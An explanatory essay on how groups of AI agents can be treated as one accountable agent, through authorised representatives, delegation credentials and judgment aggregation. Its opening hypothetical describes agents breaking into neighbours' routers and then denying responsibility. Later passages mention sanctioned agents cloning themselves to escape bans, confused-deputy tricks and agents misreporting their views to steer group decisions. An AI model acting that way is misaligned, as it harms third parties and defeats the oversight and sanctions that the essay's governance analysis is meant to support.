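# Binding several AI agents into one accountable agent

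## What makes many agents count as one

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task by planning and acting with little supervision. Today it usually runs on a large language model. AI agents increasingly work in groups, where they use one another's services, start copies of themselves and can act under a common name. A group like this might count as a single agent, which can owe money, break a promise and answer for harm, or as several agents that happen to act together. Lawyers and philosophers have long debated the same question about companies, states and crowds. The question is harder for AI agents because they can copy, split and merge in ways that people cannot.

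*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an invented case set in 2030. A householder lets an assistant that runs on Anthropic's Claude model speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, others consult a service that runs on a GPT model, and a cluster of small open-source agents called Qwens examines the router's settings and surveys nearby access points. The Alexa that manages the house coordinates with them. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the house. The home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's, which is a felony under American computer-crime law. One or more of the agents had found weak routers and entered the default passwords, without "hacking" anything in the usual sense.

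The householder asks Claude to investigate. The Qwens had consulted an outside mapping service, MeshBoost, and passed its data to the Claude and GPT agents, which drew up new configurations together. An agent that identified itself as a particular build of Claude approved one of the configurations. No one claims that agent now, the Qwens no longer exist, and the remaining systems all insist that they stayed within their instructions. The number of AI actors in the story depends on how we count them. The eighteen Claudes are one agent if we count by model, but eighteen if we count by task and memory. If we count by joint effort, the Claudes and GPTs may together be one agent with the Qwens as its limbs, even though rival companies made the parts. The number matters because a penalty needs a target, so Arbel and colleagues want both a link from each AI action to a responsible human ("thin identity")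 and a way to distinguish one AI agent from another by its stable, coherent goals ("thick identity").

In a simple example, three clinics each use an AI agent to buy supplies. The agents are A, B and C, and each clinic is its agent's principal, the party the agent acts for. A prioritizes low prices, B fast delivery, and C high-quality gloves and syringes. Suppliers charge less per box on large orders, so the three agents consider buying through one joint buyer. They would delegate to it, giving it authority to act for them within a mandate that states what it may buy, how much it may spend and how long its authority lasts. A supplier would then see one name on the order form and would have some reason to find out who or what that name represented.

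### Agency and accountability

A system is an agent, whether or not it is conscious, if people can predict its conduct by ascribing goals and judgments to it and assuming that it acts sensibly on them. Someone who knows that an AI system wants fast delivery can predict that it will drop a supplier whose lorries arrive late, without reading its code. Arbel and colleagues defend calling current AI systems agents on practical grounds. An AI agent that plans a poetry reading chooses the venue, the guests and how to resolve a clash of dates. No human makes those decisions or knows exactly which goals guide them, since the goals emerge from the combination of training, the provider's instructions, the user's request and the circumstances.

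They argue against a strand of legal scholarship that treats AI systems as tools. They quote Jack Balkin, who held in 2015 that the key question for law is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings when machines cause injuries. The two views conflict less than they appear to, because one can accept that goals and judgments predict what an AI agent will do and still think that only people should answer for it.

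The same test extends to groups. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, ascribe agency to a group when viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. The group needs no leader (their example is an improvising jazz ensemble), and its members can want different things, but the group must prefer some outcomes to others. Any behaviour would be rational for an agent indifferent between all outcomes, so if such indifference were allowed, anything would count as an agent and calling it one would not help predict its behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore reserve "non-trivial" agency for things whose way of acting changes with the context. A joint buyer that reorders the same hundred boxes every Monday, regardless of prices or deliveries, would not qualify. A group agent, then, is a group whose joint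 conduct shows goals and judgments coherent enough for others to treat it as one agent, and there are formal tests of how far a group meets this description.

Accountability is the harder term to define. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations alone, which found 113 distinct conceptions. Bovens's definition, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, contains a widely shared core: an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. For AI agents, this comes to three requirements, the first of which is only implicit in Bovens's wording.

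Somebody must be able to attribute the act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines attribution as assigning causal responsibility for an outcome to the agents and principals whose actions produced it. This is a matter of keeping records when there is one agent, but when there are several, investigators may have to reconstruct the chain of events afterwards. Some outcomes have no single point of failure, because the behaviour emerged from the system as a whole and no agent shows it in isolation.

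The agent must also be able to explain itself. Cranefield and Oren adopt a sequence of phases in which the agent first gives its account, the other party then questions it and hears its defence, and judgment comes last. An agent that expects this must decide beforehand what information to keep. If the joint buyer keeps no record of why it chose a slow supplier, it can't explain the choice to B. An explanation can also help the agent by revealing mitigating circumstances, such as a strike at the port.

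Finally, a sanction must change what the agent does. The definition has to be stricter here than Bovens's, which requires only that the actor may face consequences. Arbel and colleagues show why with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. Suppose instead that both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to everything Betty does, and Betty will carry on for both of them. Deterrence requires treating the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. Sanctions can also take forms other than fines. In one account that Cranefield and Oren survey, sanctions include taking back the power that one party had transferred to the other, which for the joint buyer would mean losing its mandate.

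A group can be unified without being accountable. Suppose the joint buyer is one program with steady goals, whose conduct any supplier can predict. It orders a thousand boxes of gloves and refuses to pay, so the supplier bars it. The supplier knows which agent cheated it, but the ban has no effect because the program registers under a new name by the next morning. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the possibility that a sanctioned AI agent could clone itself and acquire new credentials, much as the people behind a failed firm start a "phoenix company" to escape its liabilities.

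Conversely, a group of agents can be accountable even if its members don't act in a unified way. Suppose that A, B and C disagree about every purchase, and that each places its own orders under the common name. Their clinics, however, have guaranteed one another's debts and paid a deposit, and one clinic's manager keeps the records and handles complaints. A supplier with an unpaid invoice can question the manager and seize the deposit, and the risk of losing the deposit gives all three clinics a reason to control their agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites corporate law as a precedent for groups of AI agents, because corporate law assigns liability to the firm as a single legal entity rather than to its employees. The same passage describes the firm as a group agent, but the liability rule does not depend on that, since a creditor can collect from a registered company even when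 its managers work against each other.

### Three forms of group

The joint buyer could stand for quite different arrangements among A, B and C. Three of them can be ranked by how much decision-making the members have handed over.

Each member of a coalition keeps its own goals and acts with the others only while it judges that doing so serves those goals. A, B and C might send in their orders on the same day so that the joint buyer can bundle them and claim the discount. If A finds a cheaper source next month, it stops sending orders and owes the others nothing beyond what it has promised.

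Some philosophers use "coalition" more narrowly. In *The Tripartite Model*, the opening chapter of *Group Duties*, Collins (2019) requires that the members of a coalition openly hold the same goal and respond to one another in pursuing it, without a group-level procedure for making decisions. A goal that refers back to its holder does not qualify. Two tennis players who each want to win have incompatible goals, though they can form a coalition around playing tennis. By this standard, A, B and C share a goal if each wants the joint order to reach the discount, but not if each only wants cheap gloves for its own clinic. Game theorists use the term more loosely, to include members who cooperate purely for their own gain. This looser sense fits the three buyers, but Jørgensen and colleagues note that game-theoretic models of how coalitions form do not address whether the result is a unified agent.

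A group with a common decision procedure decides as a group. Suppose the three agents vote on each supplier and the majority binds them all. When A is outvoted, it pays its share of the faster, more expensive delivery but still prefers low prices. Collins calls such a group a collective and sets three conditions. First, the members commit, at least tacitly, to abide by the results. Second, the group's decisions derive from the members' input, but through a different process from the one any member uses for its own decisions. Third, carrying out a decision requires actions by members that also count as actions of the group.

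The bar for being a collective is low enough that three friends at the beach who talk until they agree on lunch meet it. If each is trying to please the others, they may end up eating somewhere none of them wanted to go. Collins does require the group's decision procedure to operate more or less rationally. If the votes of A, B and C commit them both to buying a product and to not buying it, they have a procedure but are not yet a group agent. Members can usually leave, though often on terms the group has set.

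Collins also draws a moral distinction between coalitions and collectives. In her *Precis of Group Duties* she argues that only something able to make a decision can bear a duty, and that coalitions cannot make decisions. "The coalition ought to pay" would then loosely mean that each member ought to act, taking the others into account, so that the supplier gets its money. She reasons that whoever fulfils a duty earns moral worth, which requires a decision made for the right reasons. A supplier who regards a debt as a purely legal matter could reject this premise about moral worth and still ask who owes the money.

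When agents merge, the founders disappear. In *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list message, Dai (2008) considered two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have more trouble getting the people inside the firm to serve its interests. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive to two AIs, which could do it by creating a third. The later post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* describes the merger as combining utility functions, which are rules that score outcomes by how much an agent prefers them. Both are conjectures about what will be easy for AI systems.

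In the clinic example, A, B and C would build a new agent, D, that scores every possible order half on price, a quarter on speed and a quarter on quality. They would hand D their accounts and shut down, leaving D alone to decide. A's concern for price would remain as the weight D gives to price, and A could not leave because it would no longer exist. The first clinic could still take its business elsewhere, but that would not bring back A, its former buyer.

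Collins concludes that her own categories, which are collectives, coalitions and "combinations" (any collection of agents that is neither), differ in kind. A protest movement may pass from one to another with no clear date for the change, but no single quantity increases along the way. The order here should not be read as a smooth scale either. For example, how hard it is to leave need not correspond to who decides. A coalition whose members have each put down a large deposit can be harder to quit than a voting group that releases anyone at a day's notice.

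Withdrawal also differs from defection. A member defects by breaking the group's agreement while remaining in the group, and withdraws by leaving and taking back the authority or resources it had given the group. A founder of D can do neither, but any of the three buyers could do either. Suppose they have agreed to get all their gloves through the joint buyer. If A accepts a private offer on gloves from another supplier and continues to draw syringes at the group's price, A has defected. If A instead gives notice, cancels the joint buyer's mandate and reclaims its share of the deposit, A has withdrawn. The difference matters to outsiders because after a defection the joint buyer still has authority to order in A's name, and a supplier may rely on it. After a withdrawal the joint buyer has no such authority, although somebody must still pay for the orders already on their way.

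### Five views and four questions

Behind these arrangements lie five views of what makes many agents one.

- Many agents are one when all of them have authorised the same representative, so that its acts within the mandate count as the acts of the whole group.
- They are one when a common procedure turns their separate preferences or judgments into a single set that the group acts on.
- They are one when their goals have merged into the goals of one new agent.
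- They are one, as far as they ever can be, when a standing bargain gives each of them reason to go on acting with the others.
- They are one when an owner or a company answers for whatever any of them does.

The views differ on four questions. The first is unity, or what has to be single. A representative can give three quarrelling buyers one spokesman, an owner can give them one address for complaints, and a merger leaves only one set of goals. The second is withdrawal, or whether a member can take back what it gave and whether the group is still the same group afterwards. Withdrawal is always possible under a bargain, while a merger of D's kind rules it out from the start. The third is commitment, or what holds a member to the agreement when it would gain by breaking it. This could be, for example, a promise, a penalty, the way the agents' makers designed them, or the expectation of further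 gains. The fourth is responsibility, or who has to explain and pay when the group has done harm. If an owner's liability makes the agents one, naming the owner answers the questions of unity and responsibility together. On the rival views, one can know that A, B and C form a single agent and still not know whom the supplier should bill.

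## Acting through one authorised representative

A supplier unsure whom to bill can check the name on the order form and ask who authorised the buyer to use it. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes built a theory of the state on similar questions about authorisation. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, the sixteenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that a multitude becomes one person when a single man or assembly represents it with the consent of every member, even if the members agree on nothing else.

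### Author and actor

Hobbes traced the word "person" back to the Latin for a stage mask. An actor speaks and acts for somebody else, and the author owns the actor's words and deeds, much as an owner owns goods. An author who has the right to do a certain act can license an actor to do it for him. Any agreement the actor makes within that licence binds the author as fully as if he had made it himself. The author is thus a principal, the actor a representative, and the licence a mandate.

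A hospital can have a master who acts for it, but Hobbes held that lifeless things cannot authorise anyone, so the master's authority must come from the hospital's owners or governors. The three clinics are in the same position, so their managers have to supply whatever authority A, B and C pass on.

According to Hobbes, three clinics with one buyer count as one person because "the unity of the representer, not the unity of the represented" makes the person one. A, B and C may never agree about what matters most in an order. But when their joint buyer orders a thousand boxes of gloves, there is one order and one party to discuss it with, although all three clinics are its authors.

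The view is attractive because it requires so little of the members. Each clinic consents once to a particular representative, and the supplier only has to check that consent. Even rivals who agree on nothing else can do this. If unity depended on shared opinions, the clinics would stop being one agent each time they disagreed, and a supplier would have to study their opinions before every sale. The theory also limits which of the representative's actions each member owns. For Hobbes, each member is a separate author who gives authority on his own behalf, and a member who sets limits owns no more than he commissioned. A clinic that authorised the purchase of gloves is not the author of an order for an X-ray machine, even if the other two clinics signed wider mandates.

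In the next chapter, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, Hobbes argued that simple agreement is not enough. People who unite for one battle act on one judgment for a while, then fall out once they no longer share an enemy. Bees and ants live together without a ruler, but he thought this was because their private good and common good are the same. Human agreement, in his view, rests on covenants and needs a common power to maintain it. A, B and C are closer to the people because their clinics want different things, though copies of one AI program with one goal may be closer to the bees. Hobbes's remedy is a covenant in which each person agrees with every other to give up the right to govern himself to the same representative, on condition that the other does too. He called the result "more than consent, or concord" and a real unity.

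### The law of agency

Modern agency law deals with the same relation in everyday commerce. Its "agent" is typically a person, such as a broker or a purchasing manager, who deals with third parties on behalf of a principal. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes the law's purpose as sparing third parties from having to find out who is ultimately responsible.

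Actual authority is what the principal has granted, whether expressly or by implication. If a clinic tells its purchasing manager to buy gloves, for example, the manager also has implied authority to arrange their delivery. Apparent authority arises when the principal's own conduct gives a third party reasonable grounds to think that the representative has permission. The principal must then honour the deal even if it never gave that permission. Hobbes put this risk on the third party, writing that someone who deals with an actor without knowing his authority does so "at his own peril". The modern rule moves much of the risk to the principal so that people can trade without investigating every signatory's authority.

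South and colleagues are unsure how these doctrines will adapt to AI agents, because concepts like intent and consent are hard to apply to them. They discuss a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its online chatbot had given. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's systems and held the airline responsible. The joint buyer, however, acts for three clinics rather than one company, and a supplier that relied on its apparent authority would have to show that each clinic had helped to create that appearance.

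When a representative exceeds its mandate and the principal has done nothing to suggest it had the authority, the principal owes nothing. Hobbes concluded that an actor who feigns authority binds only himself. The common law similarly allows a claim against someone who wrongly professed to have authority, but such a claim is worth little against a program with no assets.

The principal can also adopt an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The principal is then treated as if it had authorised the act from the start. It must know the important facts when it ratifies, and it must accept the whole transaction, so a clinic cannot keep a discount and reject the delivery charge that came with it. Hobbes described something similar for people who have lost their reason. A guardian can act for them, and they become authors of what the guardian did if they judge it reasonable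 once they recover.

A principal can usually revoke a representative's actual authority at any time by telling the representative, even if it promised not to and has to pay damages for breaking the promise. Apparent authority can last longer. A supplier that has filled the representative's orders for months, and hasn't heard of the change, may still be able to hold the principal to the next order. A principal that dismisses a representative therefore has good reason to tell the people the representative dealt with.

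### Passing authority between AI agents

Hobbes noted that a stranger may demand proof of an actor's authority, which software can supply instantly. South and colleagues extend OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets someone give a calendar service access to an airline itinerary without sharing a password. In their scheme, a human logs in with an identity provider, a service that confirms people's identities, and registers an AI agent there. The human then signs a delegation token that refers to two other tokens, one for the human and one for the agent. The delegation token can also specify what the agent may do, when the permission ends and where to check whether the human has revoked it. A supplier can then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for and what the agent may do.

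*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a similar credential, which a human owner issues to one particular agent. It separates this delegation from ownership, which ties the agent to the human responsible for it. Delegation gives the agent a right to act for a set period, which the human can cut short.

A credential can limit an agent to certain tasks, such as restocking gloves, or to certain resources, such as one bank account and a list of suppliers. South and colleagues recommend using resource limits as the foundation, written in a formal language that ordinary software can enforce. A language model may misread an instruction in plain English, or an attacker may persuade the model to ignore it. A model can help translate a manager's wishes into formal rules, but the manager should review the translation.

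Authority should then narrow each time an agent delegates a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes that an agent pass on only the permissions a sub-task requires, so that an attacker who captures a sub-agent gains little. It also suggests rules on which permissions an agent may pass on. For example, an agent that is good at buying gloves may be bad at judging other buyers, so an outside verifier might have to approve its choice of sub-agent.

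*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) lists further limits. A bound, K, sets the maximum number of further hand-overs. If K is 0, the recipient cannot pass the authority on, and if K is 1, it can do so once. A condition makes the authority valid only in certain circumstances, such as while the agent operates inside the company's network or until an expiry date. A delegation can also require approval by n of m principals, such as two managers out of three.

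Ibrahim and Li object that an ordinary token's contents stay fixed once it is issued, while circumstances change. They instead propose a graph that records who has delegated to whom, which the system consults whenever an agent asks for access. They prove that an agent can pass this check only if some human has permission to use the resource, an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that human to the agent, and the agent is working in a context that covers the resource. The proof does not cover agents that bypass the check. The basic model also cannot count approvals, so a trusted component outside it has to confirm, for example, that two of three managers have agreed before the delegation enters the graph.

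Such checks appear to be quick. On the largest of Ibrahim and Li's synthetic test graphs, with about 786,000 recorded relations, the median check took under 7 milliseconds, roughly 1.3 times as long as in the same system without agents. Some checks took much longer, and the average time more than doubled, but even that delay would hardly matter for orders of medical supplies.

The recipient of a token has to look up whether the permission still stands, whereas in the graph design the principal revokes a permission by removing a link, and the next request that depends on that link fails. Tomašev and colleagues also propose automatically revoking permissions when an agent's reputation drops suddenly or monitoring software flags suspicious behaviour, and cancelling active permissions all along the chain.

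### Three orders

Suppose each clinic's manager authorises its agent to spend 40,000 on gloves and syringes between 1 March and 31 May, and allows this authority to be handed over twice. A, B and C each use the first hand-over to pass their 40,000 to the joint buyer, which can now spend 120,000. The joint buyer uses the second to give a sub-agent 15,000 for gloves, drawing 5,000 from each clinic. The sub-agent has no hand-overs left, so it cannot appoint anyone. The clinics share the cost of every order equally, and any order above 60,000 needs advance approval from two of the three managers.

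On 10 March the sub-agent orders gloves for 9,000. The supplier's software traces the chain back to the joint buyer, then to A, B and C, and finally to the three managers. The signatures are valid, the date falls within the period, the mandate covers gloves, and the amount is below 15,000. An order of this size needs no special approval. Each clinic is the author of its share and owes 3,000. The sub-agent has 6,000 left to spend, and each clinic has 37,000 left of its original 40,000.

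Somebody has to keep that tally, because the figure of 15,000 in a signed credential does not fall as the sub-agent spends. A supplier that checked only the credential would accept two orders of 10,000. Narrowing the authority at each step does not solve this, because the joint buyer could appoint ten sub-agents with 15,000 each, and together they could try to spend 150,000 against its own limit of 120,000. Tomašev and colleagues recommend writing permission rules as code, partly so that an organisation can check the combined effect of many separate grants.

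On 20 March the joint buyer orders syringes for 72,000. It has 111,000 left, but only B's manager has approved the order and the mandate requires two approvals. A supplier that checks the approvals will refuse the order. If the supplier ships the syringes without checking, Hobbes would say that it acted at its own peril and that the clinics owe nothing. Under modern law the supplier might argue that the buyer had apparent authority, especially if the clinics had paid for similar orders before without complaint. That argument is weaker when a check would have taken a moment, and South and colleagues expect verifiable delegation to reduce the need for the doctrine. They also point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted. Under that act, a party that skips an agreed security procedure may have to bear the consequences of an error the procedure would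 have caught. A court might reason similarly about a supplier that had agreed to check credentials and did not.

If a clinic decides it wants the syringes after all, its manager can ratify the order for that clinic by accepting it with knowledge of the facts. If A's manager approves on 21 March, two managers will have agreed, but C's clinic can still object, because its mandate required two approvals before the order and the other clinics cannot ratify on its behalf.

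At noon on 1 April, C revokes the joint buyer's authority on its manager's instructions. At two o'clock the sub-agent orders gloves for its remaining 6,000. A supplier that checks the chain finds that C's link has been revoked. The other two clinics' authority still covers 4,000 of the price, so the supplier can reduce the order or decline it. If the supplier checked the credential only that morning, it had no notice of the change. C's clinic may then still owe 2,000 under apparent authority, even though the sub-agent no longer had actual authority from C. Requiring suppliers to check again for every order would reduce this risk. In either case, C's clinic still owes its 3,000 for the March gloves.

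Whether C's revocation works depends on how the clinics hold their money. Ibrahim and Li's check succeeds as long as at least one valid chain starts with a human who has permission, so their result on revocation guarantees a refusal only when no other valid chain remains. If the clinics had pooled the 120,000 in one account that any manager could spend from, the joint buyer could still spend C's money under the authority A gave it. C's 40,000 therefore has to be in an account over which the other managers have no rights.

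C's departure also leaves only two managers, so the two-approval rule now requires both to agree, and either can block a large order. Hobbes observed that a representative body with an even number of members is often "mute and incapable of action", and he argued that a body in which every member has a veto is not a representative at all. The remaining clinics need a new rule for large orders.

### Permission and service

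These checks only test whether an order was permitted, so an order can pass them all without benefiting the clinics. After the supplier turns down the 72,000 order, the joint buyer could place two orders of 36,000 with a firm that charges a fifth more than its rivals. Both orders would stay below the threshold and pass every check.

This is a version of the principal-agent problem, in which a delegate's aims differ from those of the party it serves. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a badly specified goal can cause this problem even when an AI delegate has no secret agenda. They also describe the "confused deputy", an agent with valid credentials that an outsider tricks into misusing them. Long chains of delegation make matters worse, because a small misunderstanding at the top can pass down the whole chain if every agent carries out any request that breaks no firm rule.

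A defender of Hobbes can reply that authorship was never meant to guarantee good service. A client who empowers a lawyer to settle a case is bound by the settlement even if it is poor, and the other side may rely on it. If the clinics could disown every purchase that disappointed them, no supplier would deal with the joint buyer. The clinics can instead improve the mandate, for instance by adding together all orders placed with one supplier in the same week. They could also require more approvals, but South and colleagues and Tomašev and colleagues both warn that people who receive too many requests tend to approve them without reading.

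The reply seems right about whose act the overpriced order was. Even on this reply, though, authorisation provides only part of accountability. The credentials link the order to the joint buyer and the joint buyer to the three clinics, but they don't record why the joint buyer chose the supplier. To learn the reason, the clinics need the joint buyer's own records, and if the reason is bad, they need the power to dismiss the joint buyer.

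### Dismissing the representative

Hobbes's subjects do not have that power. In "Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution", the eighteenth chapter of *Leviathan*, those who voted against the chosen sovereign authorise his acts just as much as those who voted for him. He also cannot forfeit his position by breaking the covenant, because the subjects made it with one another and he is not a party to it. C, by contrast, dismissed the joint buyer with a single message. A critic could conclude that software delegation never creates the unity Hobbes had in mind, and that the clinics are a coalition that shares a representative for as long as each member finds it useful.

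However, the theory of representation in chapter 16 does not depend on permanence, and it covers attorneys and deputies with limited commissions. Hobbes needed a lasting authority in chapter 17 because his subject there was security, and an alliance that breaks up after one battle leaves its members exposed. Clinics that buy gloves together can manage with a less permanent authority. Their suppliers mainly need to know that revocation applies only to future orders, so that C's clinic cannot disown the gloves it ordered in March. The clinics can also use the power to dismiss their representative as a sanction.

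Dismissing an agent does not require shutting it down. The theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) separates the power to revoke an agent's mandate from the power to shut the agent down. A customer may be able to revoke the mandate while only the vendor that runs the agent can shut it down. For example, C can end the joint buyer's authority to act for its clinic, and the joint buyer can continue to work for the other two.

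The clinics could also move closer to Hobbes, in whose covenant each person gives up his right on condition that the others do the same. With conditional delegation, they could write a similar term into software, making each clinic's authorisation valid only while the other two are. C's revocation would then end the whole arrangement, which would give any clinic that benefited from it a reason to stay. An exit penalty, which Tomašev and colleagues allow for, would be milder. The law also recognises some irrevocable mandates, chiefly those that a lender holds as security for a debt. Each of these devices makes the group more stable but makes it harder for a dissatisfied clinic to dismiss a bad buyer.

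### When the representative is itself many

A harder problem for the view is that the representative may not be one agent. Hobbes could assume that one man is one agent, but the joint buyer may run as dozens of copies, like the Claude assistant that started seventeen more copies of itself to fix a slow connection. In that case, it is hard to see how the representative could unite the clinics into one agent.

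With a credential tied to a single identifier, any copy that holds the signing key acts as the joint buyer, and the clinics are responsible for what it signs. This may be enough for billing, but it does not stop two copies with the same key from ordering the same gloves twice or promising exclusive contracts to rival suppliers.

Hobbes held that when a representative is made up of several people, the majority speaks for all of them, because opposing votes cancel out and only the surplus remains uncontradicted. The copies could vote in the same way. But the unity of the clinics would then depend on a voting rule inside their representative, and a rule that gives a clear decision on one order may still produce contradictory decisions over a series of orders.

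## Forming one judgment out of many

Contradictory decisions are a problem for any agent, because it cannot act on two judgments that conflict. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit build their account of group agency around this problem. In their view, many agents become one when a procedure gives the group coherent judgments and goals of its own. The members can still disagree, and they don't need a single representative.

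In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) requires any agent to have states that represent how the world is, states that represent how it would like the world to be, and a capacity to act on both. Jørgensen and colleagues treat a group as an agent if doing so predicts its behaviour. List treats successful prediction only as evidence that the group has these states and this capacity.

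### The discursive dilemma

Suppose the clinics want the joint buyer to sign a one-year contract with a glove supplier if and only if the supplier is reliable and the price is fair. A, B and C all accept this rule and vote on each question.

| | Is the supplier reliable? | Is the price fair? | Should we sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

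Each agent has applied the rule correctly to its own opinions. But if the joint buyer follows the majority on every question, it concludes that the supplier passes both tests and that the buyer should not sign.

Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. Two of three judges may find that a contract was valid, and two that the defendant's conduct breached it, while only one finds both and so holds the defendant liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group that follows the majority on every question may contradict itself, and to stay consistent it must sometimes overrule a majority.

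The questions can come up at different times. In one of their examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes limit what it can sensibly decide. A joint buyer that places orders all year will build up a similar record of past decisions.

### The impossibility theorem

One might blame majority voting and look for a better rule. List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet four conditions together.

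Universal domain requires the rule to work for any combination of opinions, as long as each member's own opinions are rational. Collective rationality requires the group's judgments to be rational too, meaning complete, consistent and deductively closed. They are complete if, for every proposition under consideration, the group accepts either it or its negation, and consistent if the group never accepts both. They are deductively closed if the group accepts any proposition under consideration that follows from others it has accepted.

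Anonymity requires the rule to treat members alike, so that if B and C swapped opinions, the result would stay the same. Systematicity requires the group's judgment on each proposition to depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. If the same members support two propositions, the group must therefore accept both or neither.

The theorem applies to any group of at least two members that judges two independent propositions, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction. The clinics' votes are enough to prove it for three members. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter. "The supplier is reliable", "the price is fair" and "the supplier does not pass both tests" each have two supporters, so the group must either accept all three, which is a contradiction, or reject all three. If it rejects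 them, completeness forces it to accept that the supplier passes both tests while denying that it passes either.

The argument holds however many votes a proposition needs, so a rule requiring unanimity would fail too. To extend the proof to five members or any larger odd number, List adds members in pairs, one who accepts both propositions and one who accepts neither. With an even number, he can arrange a tie between the conjunction and its negation, so that the group has to accept both or neither.

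Systematicity is the easiest condition to question, and List and Pettit admit that it is demanding. It requires the group to treat signing as a separate question, although every member derives that answer from the other two. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show that weakening it is not enough. They let a group use different methods for different questions, but still require its answer to each question to depend only on the members' answers to that question. They also require that the rule favour neither of two rival positions when the group splits between them, and that the group keep its judgment when another member comes to accept it. No rule meets these requirements together with universal domain, collective rationality and anonymity if three or more questions are connected in the way the clinics' questions are.

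Their result also covers numerical estimates. Suppose A expects the clinics to need 100 boxes at 9 each, B expects 200 at 4, and C expects 150 at 8, so their estimates of the total cost are 900, 800 and 1,200. If the joint buyer takes the median, or middle, estimate of the number of boxes, the price and the total cost, it plans to buy 150 boxes at 8 with a budget of 900, but they would cost 1,200. Averages don't solve the problem either, since they give 150 boxes at 7, which would cost 1,050, but a budget of about 967.

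The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved a similar theorem about preferences half a century before List and Pettit. Suppose A ranks the cheapest supplier first, the fastest second and the one with the best quality third. B ranks them fastest, best, cheapest, and C ranks them best, cheapest, fastest. Majorities then prefer the cheapest to the fastest, the fastest to the best, and the best to the cheapest, so the group has no top choice. Arrow considered rules that respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options only by how members rank those two, and let no member dictate the result. He showed that, with three or more options, no such rule can turn every set of individual rankings into a coherent group ranking. The theorem doesn't cover rules that also use the strength of each preference, as a merger of utility functions would.

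List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, a companion paper with the same main title, compare the judgment theorem with earlier results on preferences. One is May's theorem of 1952, which they describe as showing that only majority voting satisfies a set of attractive minimal conditions when a group chooses between two options. The clinics could safely use majority voting to choose between two suppliers if nothing else depended on the answer.

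### Ways out and their costs

A group can avoid contradiction by giving up one of the conditions, but many ways of doing so give members a reason to lie. Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if a member can sometimes move the group's answer to a question closer to the member's own sincere answer by misreporting its views.

With premise-based voting, the members vote on reliability and price, and the joint buyer deduces whether to sign. It signs and can give coherent reasons, but it overrules two of its three members. B can prevent this by falsely voting that the supplier is unreliable. C sincerely votes the same way, so the majority now judges the supplier unreliable and the joint buyer declines the contract. If the supplier asks why, the joint buyer will give this false judgment as its reason, and it may rely on the same judgment when it places later orders.

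Premise-based voting also requires the members to agree on which questions are the premises. List and Pettit note that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. C might be surer that the contract is a bad idea than of anything about the supplier's record, and want to reason from that judgment back to the premises.

With conclusion-based voting, the members vote only on whether to sign, and the joint buyer declines. No member gains by lying in a single yes-or-no majority vote. However, the joint buyer then has no view of its own on reliability or price, which is a serious drawback for a group that has to explain itself. It can't tell a supplier which test it failed, and if it polled its members to find out, majorities would say that the supplier had passed both.

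The members could instead settle the questions in a fixed order and let earlier answers bind later ones. If they vote on reliability and then price, they must sign. If they vote on signing first, they decline. Voting on reliability next then forces them to conclude that the price is unfair, although A and C think it fair, while voting on price next forces them to conclude that the supplier is unreliable. The same honest votes produce three different sets of judgments, so whoever sets the order has great influence. Members can also lie on an early question to change a later answer, as B did.

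Letting one member decide guarantees coherence if that member is coherent. If A decides, the joint buyer signs, and B and C gain nothing by lying because their votes do not count. However, the group's judgments are then simply A's. List and Pettit suggest a milder version in which one member decides only when the votes conflict, perhaps subject to appeal. But B can keep A from deciding by lying about reliability again, which makes the majority judgments consistent. The joint buyer then declines.

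Some experiments with AI agents already give one member the role of forming the group's judgment. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), a "representative agent" reads its peers' answers and must reach a single coherent conclusion. Its instructions require it to consider every answer but let it decide how much weight to give each.

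A group can also avoid contradiction by taking no view on questions that divide its members too much. List proved that this works if the group accepts a proposition only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members do, where k is the number of questions. With three questions, more than two-thirds of the members must accept it, which here means all three agents. A, B and C are not unanimous on any question, so the joint buyer would have no view on reliability, price or signing. List and Pettit expect most groups to find this paralysing.

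Dietrich and List also discuss rules that choose the consistent set of judgments with the smallest total distance from the members' own. If distance is the number of answers that differ, the positions of A, B and C tie at four differences each, so the group also needs a tie-breaking rule.

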